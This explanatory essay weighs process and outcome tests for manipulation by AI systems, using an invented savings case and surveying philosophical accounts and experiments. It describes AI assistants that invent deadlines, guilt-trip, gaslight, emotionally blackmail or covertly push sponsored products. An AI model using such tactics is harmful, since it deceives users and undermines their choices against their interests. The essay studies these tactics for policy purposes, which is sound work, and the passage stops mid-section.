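# Process tests and outcome tests for manipulation by AI systems

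## What are the two tests, and why does the choice between them matter?

Manipulation is a kind of influence that most people object to, even when they cannot define it exactly. Guilt trips and invented deadlines are familiar examples. AI systems now talk with hundreds of millions of people, and rules against manipulation by them have started to appear. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues note in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) that several AI developers mention the problem in the documents they publish about their models, and that the European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative practices.

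Anyone who writes a rule against manipulation has to decide what counts as manipulation. A process test looks at how the influence works, particularly whether it bypasses or damages the person's ability to think the matter through. An outcome test looks at whether the influence leaves the person worse off or changes them in a way they would reject. The choice between the tests is still open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, reports that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence.

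### The savings case

Suppose Marta has £10,000 to save and asks an AI assistant which of two savings funds to choose. The open fund pays 3% a year, and she can take her money out whenever she likes. The locked fund pays 5% a year but keeps 6% of the balance if she withdraws within five years. She would pick the open fund on her own, but the assistant leads her to choose the locked one.

Whether this benefits Marta depends on when she withdraws the money. If she leaves it invested for five years, she gets about £12,760 from the locked fund instead of about £11,590 from the open fund, so the assistant's influence has made her about £1,170 richer. If she has to withdraw everything after one year, she gets £9,870 instead of £10,300, so the influence has cost her £430. Both results depend on a baseline, meaning what Marta would have done without the assistant's influence.

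Marta and her funds are invented, but Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran a similar experiment. Participants split a hypothetical $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a low-risk "Global Steady Fund" and a high-risk "Future Innovation Fund". Some then chatted with a model instructed to argue for one of the funds, while others read information cards with a similar slant. Those who chatted with the model were more likely than the card readers to switch which fund they favored, and more likely to agree to stake a small bonus on their choice.

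### Terms

Influence is the widest term and covers anything the assistant does that changes what Marta believes, wants or does. Even listing the locked fund first may influence her.

Rational persuasion is influence by relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can examine and reject. The assistant persuades Marta rationally if it tells her both interest rates and the penalty, explains why the locked fund suits her plans, and lets her check the sums.

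Nonrational influence works through other means, such as mood, framing, charm or vivid images. The assistant might describe Marta turning the key in the door of the flat that her savings will buy. Much nonrational influence is innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives as examples graphic warnings about smoking, from which a smoker may learn nothing new, and dressing up for a job interview.

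*The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This does not require a false statement. Philosophers use the term "paltering" for deceiving someone with true statements. For example, if the locked fund opened on Monday, the assistant could truthfully tell Marta on Tuesday that no saver has ever paid the penalty, to make her think the fund has had years of satisfied customers.

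Coercion limits a person's options until only one makes sense. An assistant that controlled Marta's bank account would coerce her if it refused to pay her rent until she signed up for the locked fund.

Manipulation is the hardest of these terms to define. In a clear example, the assistant falsely tells Marta that the locked fund closes to new savers at midnight, and she signs in a hurry. Philosophers mostly agree that manipulation differs from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is. Their main proposals are that it bypasses reason, that it tricks people into faulty states of mind, and that it puts pressure on them.

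Writers on AI also define manipulation and persuasion differently. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making, and distinguish it from persuasion, by which they mean giving reasons. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" for both reason-giving and manipulation. They acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

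### Two tests and four versions of the case

Under a process test, influence is manipulative because of how it works on the person, regardless of its effects. Under an outcome test, influence is manipulative if it harms the person's interests or produces a change they would not endorse.

The distinction between process and outcome comes from work by El-Sayed and colleagues on two kinds of harm. They define process harm as the damage manipulation does to a person's autonomy or thinking, and outcome harm as the damage that follows from successful influence. Manipulation, as they define it, always does process harm and may also do outcome harm. Rational persuasion does no process harm, but it can still do outcome harm, as when an AI system gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily and the person then develops an eating disorder. On this view, whether influence is manipulative depends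 only on the process, and a bad outcome is an additional harm. An outcome test conflicts with this view because it uses the result to decide whether the influence was manipulative.

Two possible conversations and two possible futures show where the tests disagree. In the honest conversation, the assistant tells Marta both rates and the penalty, asks when she will need the money, learns that she has no plans for it, and recommends the locked fund, explaining why. In the dishonest conversation, it invents the midnight deadline. In the good future, Marta leaves the money alone for five years, while in the bad one she loses her job after a year and withdraws everything.

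| | Good result (£1,170 better off) | Bad result (£430 worse off) |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean technique** (rates, penalty, reasons) | *Sound advice that pays off.* Process test: not manipulative. Outcome test: not manipulative. | *Sound advice that costs her.* Process test: not manipulative. Outcome test: manipulative. |
| **Suspect technique** (invented deadline) | *The lie that pays off.* Process test: manipulative. Outcome test: not manipulative. | *The lie that costs her.* Process test: manipulative. Outcome test: manipulative. |

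The tests disagree about the sound advice that leaves her worse off and the lie that benefits her. Calling the sound advice manipulative seems plainly wrong, so a defender of outcome tests would want to refine the test, perhaps by counting only harm the assistant could have foreseen.

The outcome test is harder to apply to the lie that pays off, because it is unclear what Marta has to endorse. On learning that there was no deadline, she might be glad of the £1,170 and still resent the lie. If that resentment counts against the assistant, then the outcome test includes a process test.

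A shopping experiment produced something like this mixture. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". When a search engine ranked the sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chat assistant had instructions to push them, 61.2% chose one, and only 22.3% of that group reported noticing any bias. The researchers then offered everyone a dollar to give up the book. Around a third kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which titles were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points among people the assistant had steered.

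So most of the people who had wanted their book still wanted it once they knew. An outcome test based on their later approval would detect little wrong, while a process test that treats hidden steering as suspect would detect a great deal. The study's design also favored good outcomes. The researchers chose the sponsored titles at random, so there was no reason for those books to be worse than the rest, whereas a real shop would presumably push whatever earned it the most.

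The closest evidence on the lie that leaves her worse off is a randomised trial with 233 people by Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Each of its hypothetical scenarios had one best option and three harmful ones. In the financial scenarios, about 60% of decisions moved to a harmful option after a chat with an assistant that had a hidden aim. With a neutral assistant, which was instructed to serve the user, the figure was 28.3% in the paper's results section and 35.8% in its abstract. By either figure, a sizeable minority of decisions got worse after a chat with the neutral assistant. An outcome test applied to one person at a time, with no baseline, would class those conversations as manipulative too.

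### Identifying manipulation and judging it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the identification question (which influences are manipulative) from the evaluation question (why manipulation is wrong). Process tests and outcome tests, as defined above, are both answers to the identification question.

Keeping the questions apart matters most when a lie benefits the person deceived. One person may say the lie was not manipulation because Marta gained. Another may say it was manipulation but the gain justified it. A third may say it was manipulation and wronged her to some degree, however much money she made. Only the first disagrees with the process test. The other two accept its result but disagree about how much it matters that the lie was manipulative. So the fact that Marta ended up better off does not by itself refute a process test.

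Philosophers already separate the question of whether an act is manipulative from whether it is wrong on balance. Susser and colleagues think that a cafeteria which puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, but that the benefit may justify it. The encyclopedia describes an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Few people would call that wrong on balance, though many would still say a non-manipulative method would have been better if one had been available.

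The encyclopedia also finds few if any defenders of the view that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it harms its target. That view implies that manipulating people for their own good is unobjectionable, but most people find something objectionable in it. This counts against harm as the whole explanation of the wrong, but less against a regulator who adopts an outcome test to catch the worst cases and accepts missing the others.

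Answers to the two questions can also cause problems in combination. If a company defines manipulation as every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and then bans all manipulation, its assistant could no longer describe the flat that Marta is saving for, or perhaps even sound encouraging.

### What a design standard has to do

A philosophical definition should fit every clear case, so one good counterexample can refute it. A design standard, which is a rule that developers build a model to follow and that other people check, can survive some counterexamples if it mostly gives the right result. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, doubts that any precise definition captures the ordinary idea of manipulation. He still proposes a legal right not to be manipulated, because he thinks an approximate definition is enough for law. But a design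 standard also has to meet demands that a philosopher can ignore.

A test that guides the model's conduct has to work before anyone knows the effect. The honest conversation with Marta is the same whether or not she later loses her job, so the assistant cannot use the result to decide what to say. Akbulut and colleagues give a similar reason for measuring process as well as outcome, which is that before a model's release, its behaviour is what testers can reliably observe. El-Sayed and colleagues add that the same influence can help one person and hurt another. For example, an AI system that persuades people to count calories can harm those who are already underweight.

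The natural reply is to prohibit influence that is likely to do harm. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act uses similar wording, covering practices that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The assistant would then have to predict how likely its influence is to harm the person it is talking to. A developer could probably estimate how many savers will withdraw early, but would find it much harder to predict whether Marta will.

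People outside the company also have to be able to check whether a model complies. An auditor can look up whether the locked fund closes at midnight. Finding out whether the fund pays the assistant's developer for each new customer is harder, because the payment appears nowhere in the conversation. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that prompts someone to stand up. The prompt may well serve the person if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative if its main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's compliance rules. According to the paper, current frameworks cannot yet reliably tell helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation apart in such systems. An outcome test is also hard to audit, because auditors would have to follow Marta for up to five years and establish which fund she would have chosen by herself.

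Finally, the standard must not treat ordinary help as manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) discusses an earlier definition, based on bypassed deliberation, faulty mental states and repercussions, that was broad enough to include a story that plays on the reader's emotions. Bengio and colleagues expect that measures against manipulation will probably also limit some beneficial educational, emotional and commercial uses of AI. Many people ask to be influenced by more than information, and El-Sayed and colleagues point to the demand for persuasive techniques in coaching and weight management. Marta might want an assistant that nags her into saving every month, and a rule that treated all nagging as manipulation would prevent her from having one.

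## What makes a way of influencing someone manipulative?

A process test depends on an account of which ways of influencing people are manipulative. Philosophers' main proposals fall into three families: bypass accounts, trickery accounts and pressure accounts.

One way to compare them is to try each on the same tactics. Suppose Marta's assistant has instructions to get her into the locked fund, and can choose among five methods:

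- *Subliminal message:* The app flashes the words "choose locked" too briefly for Marta to notice, and she finds herself drawn to that fund.
- *Guilt trip:* The assistant tells her that her late grandmother, who left her the money, would be ashamed to see it earning 3%.
- *Nagging:* The assistant brings up the locked fund in every conversation for a month, until Marta gives in.
- *Gaslighting:* Marta correctly remembers reading about the 6% penalty. The assistant tells her that she imagined it and often gets muddled about money, so she stops trusting her own judgment and relies on the assistant's.
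- *Emotional blackmail:* Marta enjoys her evening chats with the assistant. It tells her that it will stop being friendly if she picks the open fund.

All but the subliminal message appear among the ten everyday tactics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation. The philosopher Robert Noggle, who wrote the entry and defends his own account of manipulation, allows that a good theory might change people's minds about whether some of the ten are manipulative. So an account can be right even if it excludes one of these tactics, but if it excludes most of them, it is probably describing something other than manipulation.

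### Bypass accounts

As Gorin reports in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), the dominant view in philosophy is that manipulators always intentionally bypass or subvert the other person's rational capacities. Gorin disagrees with this view. "Bypass" can also mean several things, and which kinds of influence count as manipulative depends on the meaning used.

Taken literally, it means getting someone to act without any input from their reasoning. A working subliminal message would do that. But Noggle thinks popular culture wildly exaggerates the power of subliminal advertising and hypnosis, so the literal reading mainly covers techniques that may hardly work. The literal reading also misses the other four tactics. Marta thinks about her grandmother's disapproval, another month of reminders, or the loss of her evening chats before she decides. Even when the assistant gaslights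 her, she reasons her way to the conclusion that it is a better judge of money than she is.

A looser reading is that manipulation escapes the person's notice. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. They count an influence as hidden if the person is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. This matters to them because people can usually notice the countless influences in their lives and allow for them, but they can't allow for an influence they don't know about. People who discover one later feel "played".

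This covers the subliminal message and the gaslighting, which would probably fail if Marta saw what the assistant was doing. It also covers the many cognitive biases that work quickly and outside awareness, such as the tendency to favor whichever fund is listed first. It fits the other three tactics poorly, because guilt trips and nagging are hard to miss, and emotional blackmail works only if the target notices the threat.

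In reply, Susser and colleagues say they suspect that people who openly tempt or guilt-trip others are usually trying to hide it and failing. Such people may deserve the label "manipulative" for trying so often, but on this view they succeed in manipulating only when the target is unaware. This is plausible for some guilt trips but hard to believe about nagging, since naggers usually don't try to hide what they are doing.

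Other philosophers think manipulators conceal their motives. On Radim Belohrad's view, manipulators always give a false impression of their intentions, even if they act openly. This would cover a month of nagging if Marta took it for concern about her savings when the real purpose was to earn a commission. Noggle's counterexample, in the encyclopedia, is a teenager whose nagging for a new phone works even though the parents know exactly what the teenager wants.

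The loosest reading counts every influence other than reasons as manipulative. Joseph Raz writes that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". In the encyclopedia, Noggle considers taking "perverts" to mean that something other than reasons enters into the decision. The guilt trip now counts, and so does wearing Marta down with reminders. Emotional blackmail fits less well, because the threat does change her options, and wanting to keep a pleasant evening routine is a reason of sorts.

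Defining manipulation as nonrational influence is too broad. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, points out that people who smile at a clerk hope for better service without giving the clerk any reason to provide it. Cohen argues that speech also influences people in this way. "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a taunt, and listeners can tell which it is from the speaker's manner, not from any argument. Cohen concludes that if every nonrational influence were manipulation, all language would be manipulation.

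The bypass account therefore misses most manipulation if "bypass" is read strictly, and counts even smiling as manipulative if it is read loosely. Cass Sunstein takes a middle position, counting influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Cohen replies that what is sufficient depends on the prevailing norms in each setting, which the definition does not supply. A defender of the bypass account could also widen the idea of reason so that some emotional appeals count as rational, but would then have to say which ones, and that is nearly the same as the original question of what makes influence manipulative.

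Several philosophers ask instead whether the influence makes the person's reasoning worse. The encyclopedia quotes Jason Hanna on nonrational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". It also quotes Massimo Renzo, who thinks that a manipulator interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that the person either fails to do what they have reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Renzo's wording covers even a lie that leads someone to a good choice. Marta may have had excellent reasons to choose the locked fund, but she chose it because of a deadline that did not exist.

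Gorin's version is the most detailed. He describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and Cohen sets out his full definition. The influence has to be deliberate and non-coercive, and it has to meet one of four further conditions. Applied to Marta, they are:

- The assistant believes that she lacks sufficient reason to choose the locked fund.
- The assistant believes that she has sufficient reason, but recommends the fund for some unrelated motive, such as a commission.
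- The assistant recommends the fund because she has sufficient reason to choose it, but deliberately gets her to choose it for another reason, such as outdoing her sister.
- The assistant uses a means that does not reliably track reasons, such as a preselected option or background music.

Cohen finds problems with almost every part of Gorin's definition. A friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder does not reliably track reasons, but nobody would call it manipulation. Ulterior motives cause more difficulty. In one of Cohen's cases, Dina asks David whether she should go to a party. He truthfully tells her that she would meet people worth knowing professionally, while hoping that she will bring a friend he is interested in. Cohen does not think this is manipulation, but he thinks it would be if David sought Dina out to give her the same advice, knowing that she is attracted to him. Gorin's definition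 gives no weight to who started the conversation, so people who apply it must already have some sense of what manipulation is.

It is also unclear which reasons count. Suppose Marta's employer is about to close and she doesn't know it. Her beliefs then support the locked fund even though the facts support the open one. Noggle argues in the encyclopedia that such accounts are hard to evaluate until someone settles which kind of reason they are about.

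### Trickery accounts

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) starts from the idea that manipulators lead people astray. He pictures belief, desire and emotion as three levers, each with ideal settings. A belief should be true, and people should attend to it when, and only when, it is relevant. A desire should match what the person believes there is most reason to do. An emotion should fit the situation and draw attention to whatever matters most in it. For Noggle, a person acts manipulatively when they try to move someone's levers away from these settings.

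Each lever gives a different kind of case. Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, uses insinuations and irrelevant facts to persuade Othello that his wife is unfaithful. The psychologist B. F. Skinner's students supposedly trained him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door, which gave him a desire to move there but no reason to. Jack, who wants to spend the holidays with his own family, reminds his partner Jill that her employer may be planning layoffs, because she gives in more easily when she is anxious. Jill's anxiety may be reasonable, but it is irrelevant to how they should spend the holidays.

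On Noggle's account, emotional influence can be innocent, because whether it is manipulative depends on the direction of the push. Someone who describes starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight is not manipulating the listener. Likewise, the assistant may describe the flat that Marta is saving for if it aims to remind her what the money is for.

A more surprising consequence is that almost any technique can be used without manipulating anyone. Noggle says that a psychologist who uses conditioning to give patients desires that match the patients' own beliefs is doing therapy, not manipulation. If so, a subliminal message that drew Marta towards the fund she already thought best would apparently not be manipulative either. Cohen, however, thinks that a treatment can be both therapeutic and manipulative.

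Claudia Mills, writing about politics in 1995, gives a narrower account. In her account, a manipulator presents bad reasons as good ones and judges arguments "not by their quality, but by their efficacy", as Dunstan quotes her in *Manipulation and Influence* (2023). This fits the invented deadline well. Noggle objects that it leaves out cases where nobody offers reasons, as when Skinner's students trained him to move.

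Anne Barnhill's 2014 paper defines manipulation as influence that makes a person's beliefs, desires or emotions worse than they should be, in ways that typically go against the person's interests or probably will in the case at hand. The condition about interests adds part of an outcome test to a process account, but the word "typically" means the definition doesn't depend on a single result. Invented deadlines presumably lead savers to choose badly more often than not, so Barnhill could still call the midnight lie manipulative in the case where it earns Marta £1,170.

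Trickery accounts do well with tactics that get Marta to make an error. Gaslighting gives her a false picture of her own judgment. The guilt trip counts if it makes her feel more guilt than she should, and Dunstan accordingly separates a guilt trip from making people feel guilty about harm they have really done. (Cohen objects that people can also rub in deserved guilt in a manipulative way.)

Nagging and emotional blackmail are harder to explain as ways of causing false beliefs or inappropriate emotions. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a terrible cook called Mark who tells his wife, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." Mark only needs her to eat, and she can do that without believing anything false or feeling anything inappropriate. Klenk also imagines a politician who makes sexist remarks to provoke the opposition, knowing that their protests will put off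 undecided voters. The opponents' anger is entirely fitting, but the politician uses it against them.

### Whose standards decide?

Trickery accounts need some standard for what counts as faulty. Noggle uses the influencer's own standards because he thinks manipulation should work like lying, which depends on what the speaker believes rather than on what is true. He also thinks it makes little sense to prohibit manipulation if people cannot tell when they are doing it. Even if an adviser does not know what Marta really ought to feel, they know what they think she ought to feel.

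The drawback of this view is that sincerity becomes a defence against the charge of manipulation. Noggle accepts that a racist who stirs up racial fear, sincerely thinking it justified, is not acting manipulatively, though he adds that such a person may be doing something worse. According to the encyclopedia, Hanna judges the fault objectively instead, which would make the racist a manipulator because the fear is baseless. But then people can manipulate others without any way of knowing it. Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on the question.

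Both versions are hard to check. Suppose Smith makes Jones angry. If the test uses Smith's own standards, an observer needs to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and how Smith expects to change that. Noggle thought this so impractical that he recommended teaching people to feel guilty about their own manipulation rather than setting up a system of blame or punishment. This is a problem for anyone who wants to hold a company to a standard, and it is also unclear whether an AI system has views about what Marta should feel. With an objective standard, the observer does not have to know what Smith thinks. But Noggle doubts that objective standards for emotions exist, and reasonable people often disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance.

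Cohen argues that the trickery account picks out the wrong cases. In one example, Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D over option A, and Gabby doesn't mind which. Daphne talks her into B, then C, then D, with reasonable arguments at every step. Gabby ends up with no faulty beliefs or desires, but Cohen thinks Daphne has manipulated her by using her in a plan she never noticed. In another example, a grumpy man tells a passer-by "No clue!" to avoid a conversation about the way to the market. This causes a false belief, but Cohen doesn't consider it manipulation, because the man paid no attention to how the passer-by's mind works and had no further use for him.

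The grumpy man is the more convincing case. Daphne planned ahead and kept her plan to herself, but good teachers also lead students step by step to a conclusion without announcing it first.

### Pressure accounts

In a 1986 book on informed consent, quoted in the encyclopedia, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult, and the three call such in-between cases manipulation. This suggests a scale of pressure that runs from rational persuasion through manipulation to coercion.

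The pressure account covers the tactics that trickery accounts miss. Nagging makes it tiresome to refuse, emotional blackmail makes it lonely, and a guilt trip arguably counts too because guilt is unpleasant. But the account misses the subliminal message and the gaslighting, which attach no penalty to picking the open fund. Most philosophers who discuss pressure avoid this problem by treating it as sufficient for manipulation but not necessary. For this reason, Noggle admits in the encyclopedia that presenting pressure as a full theory is somewhat artificial.

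Even as a sufficient condition, pressure needs qualification. If the locked fund really did close at midnight, telling Marta so would put her under pressure, but the assistant would only be reporting the deadline. The amount of pressure is also a poor guide to whether influence is manipulative or coercive. Cohen compares a gang member who demands a man's shoes under threat of a beating with a bored millionaire who offers a million dollars for them. The offer may be much harder to refuse, yet people normally call the threat coercion and the teasing offer manipulation.

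The table shows which tactics count as manipulative on each account.

| | Subliminal message | Guilt trip | Nagging | Gaslighting | Emotional blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bypass: no reasoning at all** | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| **Bypass: hidden influence** | Yes | Only if hidden | No | Yes | No |
| **Bypass: any nonrational influence** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| **Bypass: worse reasoning** | Yes | If the guilt is excessive | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
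| **Trickery** | If it pulls against her own judgment | If the guilt is excessive | No | Yes | No |
| **Pressure** | No | Arguably | Yes | No | Yes |

Neither trickery nor pressure covers all five tactics, but together they come close, which is why several philosophers have tried to combine them.

### Attempts at a single account

The simplest way to combine them is with an "or". Joel Rudinow, whose 1978 paper is one of the earliest on the subject, first defined manipulation as influence "by means of deception or pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness". According to the encyclopedia, he then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator directs it at a weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. His final definition therefore includes only deception and playing on a supposed weakness. Emotional blackmail fits this definition well, because the assistant relies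 on Marta's attachment to their chats.

A definition that counts influence as manipulative if it either deceives people or plays on their weaknesses doesn't explain what the two have in common. This may not matter much for a rule, since laws often cover kinds of conduct that have little in common. *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post, raises the more practical worry that the items on a list can place conflicting demands on designers. If a definition mentions both secrecy and harm, making an influence transparent may conflict with preventing harm. For example, an assistant might speak soothingly to stop a frightened saver from making a costly withdrawal, and telling the saver so might undo the soothing effect. This is mainly a problem for lists that include harm, since a model can usually avoid both deceiving people and playing on their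 weaknesses, if necessary by saying less.

In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle looks for what trickery and pressure have in common. His Mistake Account defines manipulation as influence that works by causing a mistake in what a person thinks, wants or feels, or in how they decide. A trick introduces a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Pressure, he argues, introduces a different kind of mistake, in which the person does one thing while believing that another would be better. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will.

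On Noggle's view, manipulative pressure works only because people overreact, letting a small immediate harm outweigh a larger one. Suppose that refusing the locked fund would make Marta lose something that really matters more to her than her choice of fund. Giving in would then be sensible, and the assistant would only have changed her incentives. But a month of reminders is a small nuisance compared with five years in the wrong fund. If she gives in to stop the reminders, she is overreacting, and she may know it while she is doing it.

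In Cohen's counterexample, one parent wants to go camping and the other doesn't. While they discuss it, the keen parent calls out to ask the children who wants to go camping, and the children cheer. The reluctant parent now correctly judges that going is better than disappointing them. This looks like a clear case of manipulation by pressure, but the reluctant parent has made no mistake in giving in. Marta's assistant could do something similar by telling her partner about the flat that the locked fund might pay for, so that backing out would cause an argument at home.

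Cohen adds the case of someone who cannot decide between two options, and whose friend badgers them until they blurt out the one that was clearly better for them. The badgering did not lead them into a mistake and may have prevented one.

Noggle could answer that the camping enthusiast changed the other parent's circumstances rather than the other parent. In 1996 he set such cases aside as "maneuvering", which he compared to herding cattle, whereas he compared manipulation to riding a horse. Cohen replies that this restriction conflicts with common usage and is hard to maintain, since most current debate about manipulation concerns people who arrange the settings in which others choose. The restriction would also be odd in a rule for AI systems, which may control circumstances such as the order of the options, the defaults and the timing of every reminder.

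The dispute is unresolved. Noggle writes in the encyclopedia that it remains to be seen whether his claim about akrasia is convincing. He and Cohen published their books within months of each other, so Cohen was presumably answering earlier versions of Noggle's theory. The Journal of Practical Ethics scheduled a debate between the two for September 2026.

Cohen himself has given up on defining manipulation. *Manipulation* (2025) proposes that it is a "cluster concept", with several features that count towards it but none that is necessary. The more of these features an act has, the closer it is to a typical case. Cohen lists ten: the kind of intention the influencer has, the intensity of that intention, getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, bypassing or subverting rational control, a lack of transparency, the effect on the target, whether the influence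 serves the influencer, whether it makes the target a pawn in a larger plan, and how little influence people would expect in that situation. *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025) argues that people recognise manipulation by seeing someone operate another person like a machine.

Gaslighting Marta has nearly all of these features. Nagging has fewer, since the assistant does it openly, and a monthly reminder she asked for has almost none. Cohen's concept covers outcome as well as process, because the list includes the effect on the target. He argues that neither alone determines whether influence is manipulative. But by "outcome" he mainly means the quality of the resulting beliefs, desires and emotions, whereas an outcome test measures harm or endorsement.

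The cluster concept probably fits ordinary usage better than any of the definitions, but it is not a suitable basis for deciding what to prohibit. According to the encyclopedia, Cohen thinks that manipulation has no clear boundary and is not typically bad. His examples include calming someone's insecurities to make a conversation go smoothly, so a ban on everything that fits his concept would prohibit a fair amount of tactful behavior.

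### Instructions for a model

Each account suggests a different instruction for an AI model, and each instruction leaves something for the developer to define.

A rule based on the literal bypass account might be "Do not change what users do without any input from their reasoning." This is fairly clear, but an assistant could follow it and still nag, gaslight and blackmail. The rule "Do not influence users in ways they could not easily notice" covers more, but the developer would still have to decide what counts as easy, for which users, and what they must be able to notice. Marta can see that the locked fund comes first in the list, but she may not realise that its position makes her more likely to choose it, or that the fund pays a commission.

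The rule "influence users only by giving reasons" does not settle which tones of voice a model may use, because any wording has some tone and tone is not a reason. The rule "do not make users worse at responding to their reasons" permits a friendly tone, but anyone applying it has to decide whether the relevant reasons depend on the facts or on what the user believes.

Following Noggle's 1996 account, a company would instruct its model not to try to give users beliefs, desires or emotions that the model itself regards as faulty. A model with bad standards could follow this instruction perfectly. If Marta's assistant had learned that people with open funds ought to feel ashamed, it could shame her without breaking the instruction. An objective standard would prevent this, but then someone at the company would have to decide how much guilt a saver should feel. Barnhill's definition also requires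 a view of what is in Marta's interest, a difficulty that process tests might have been expected to avoid.

"Do not impose costs on users for refusing" is easier to apply, because anyone reading the conversation can see a threat to stop being friendly. The rule needs a minimum threshold, though, since even a second polite reminder tries Marta's patience a little. The Mistake Account would replace that threshold with the question of whether giving in was a mistake by Marta's own standards, which the conversation may not show.

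Cohen's concept provides a comparison more than a rule, since the model is meant to avoid influence that resembles clear cases of manipulation. The developer would have to decide how much weight to give each of the ten features and how much resemblance is too much. Training the model on examples that people have already judged might make it unnecessary to specify this, but the standard would then depend on those people's opinions.

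A developer might also do without a general definition of manipulation. In more recent work that the encyclopedia quotes, Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. This would work well for some features and badly for others, because some techniques are manipulative only in certain settings. For example, a rule against making users feel guilty would need an exception for users who ask how to apologise to someone they have hurt, while a rule against inventing deadlines would need few exceptions.

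## Can an AI system manipulate without intending to?

Web designers often run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a page to random groups of visitors and count which version sells more. Software can run the whole test and put the winning version live. Cardiff University's post on theories of manipulation takes an example from Harry Brignull, who writes about deceptive web design. In his example, a designer who only wants a "good" website leaves the choice to an automated test and ends up with a design that exploits visitors.

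Suppose the savings app that Marta uses does this with its sign-up page for the locked fund. Software generates the versions, and the winning version shows a countdown to midnight, although the fund isn't closing. Marta signs up in a hurry, as she did when the assistant lied to her about the deadline, but this time nobody decided to hurry her.

Many process accounts would not count unintended influence by an AI system as manipulation, because they define manipulation as something a person tries to do. For example, the accounts of Noggle (1996), Mills and Gorin all depend on what the manipulator intends or knows. If a rule included this condition, a company could avoid the rule by letting software choose the company's tactics.

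### Looking for someone who intended it

*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) considers whether the intention behind a social media feed could belong to the company, its staff or the algorithm. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can intend anything beyond what its members intend, and outsiders have to infer its aims from statements it carefully controls. Each employee may do a small part of the work without foreseeing the result. The claim that the algorithm has intentions is so controversial that Graff advises critics of online influence not to rely on it.

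This last point is weaker for today's AI assistants than for software that ranks posts, because assistants can plan and write out their reasoning. But an experiment discussed later in this section found that written reasoning can be poor evidence of intent.

One possible answer is that the countdown page manipulates nobody, because there was no intention to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this answer alongside its opposite, that manipulation requires no state of mind, and says many people will probably dislike both. A compromise is to say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or that their influence is, in Nyholm's term, "manipulation-like". This may be good philosophy, but it doesn't help rule-writers, who still have to decide whether to prohibit manipulation-like influence.

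### Recklessness, indifference and lack of care

Other philosophers still require a certain state of mind in the influencer, but make the requirement easier to meet. According to the encyclopedia, Marcia Baron thinks a manipulator needs only to aim to get someone to do what the manipulator wants and to be reckless about how, and may not even be aware of the aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Small children also seem able to manipulate people before they can form complicated plans.

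These cases make it hard to insist that manipulation requires a conscious plan. But Joan and the children want something, and A/B testing software probably doesn't. Baron's condition fits the company better, because the company wants more customers and lets the software use whatever works to attract them. To apply it, though, an investigator would have to establish what the company's staff were trying to do and how much they ignored.

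In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) defines manipulation in terms of indifference. On this definition, manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and disregard whether their method reveals any reasons for it. A car dealer who sincerely believes that a car suits the customer can still be manipulative if the dealer picks a sales pitch only because it works. In a later chapter, *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk compares this indifference to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of bullshit, speech that shows no concern for whether it is true.

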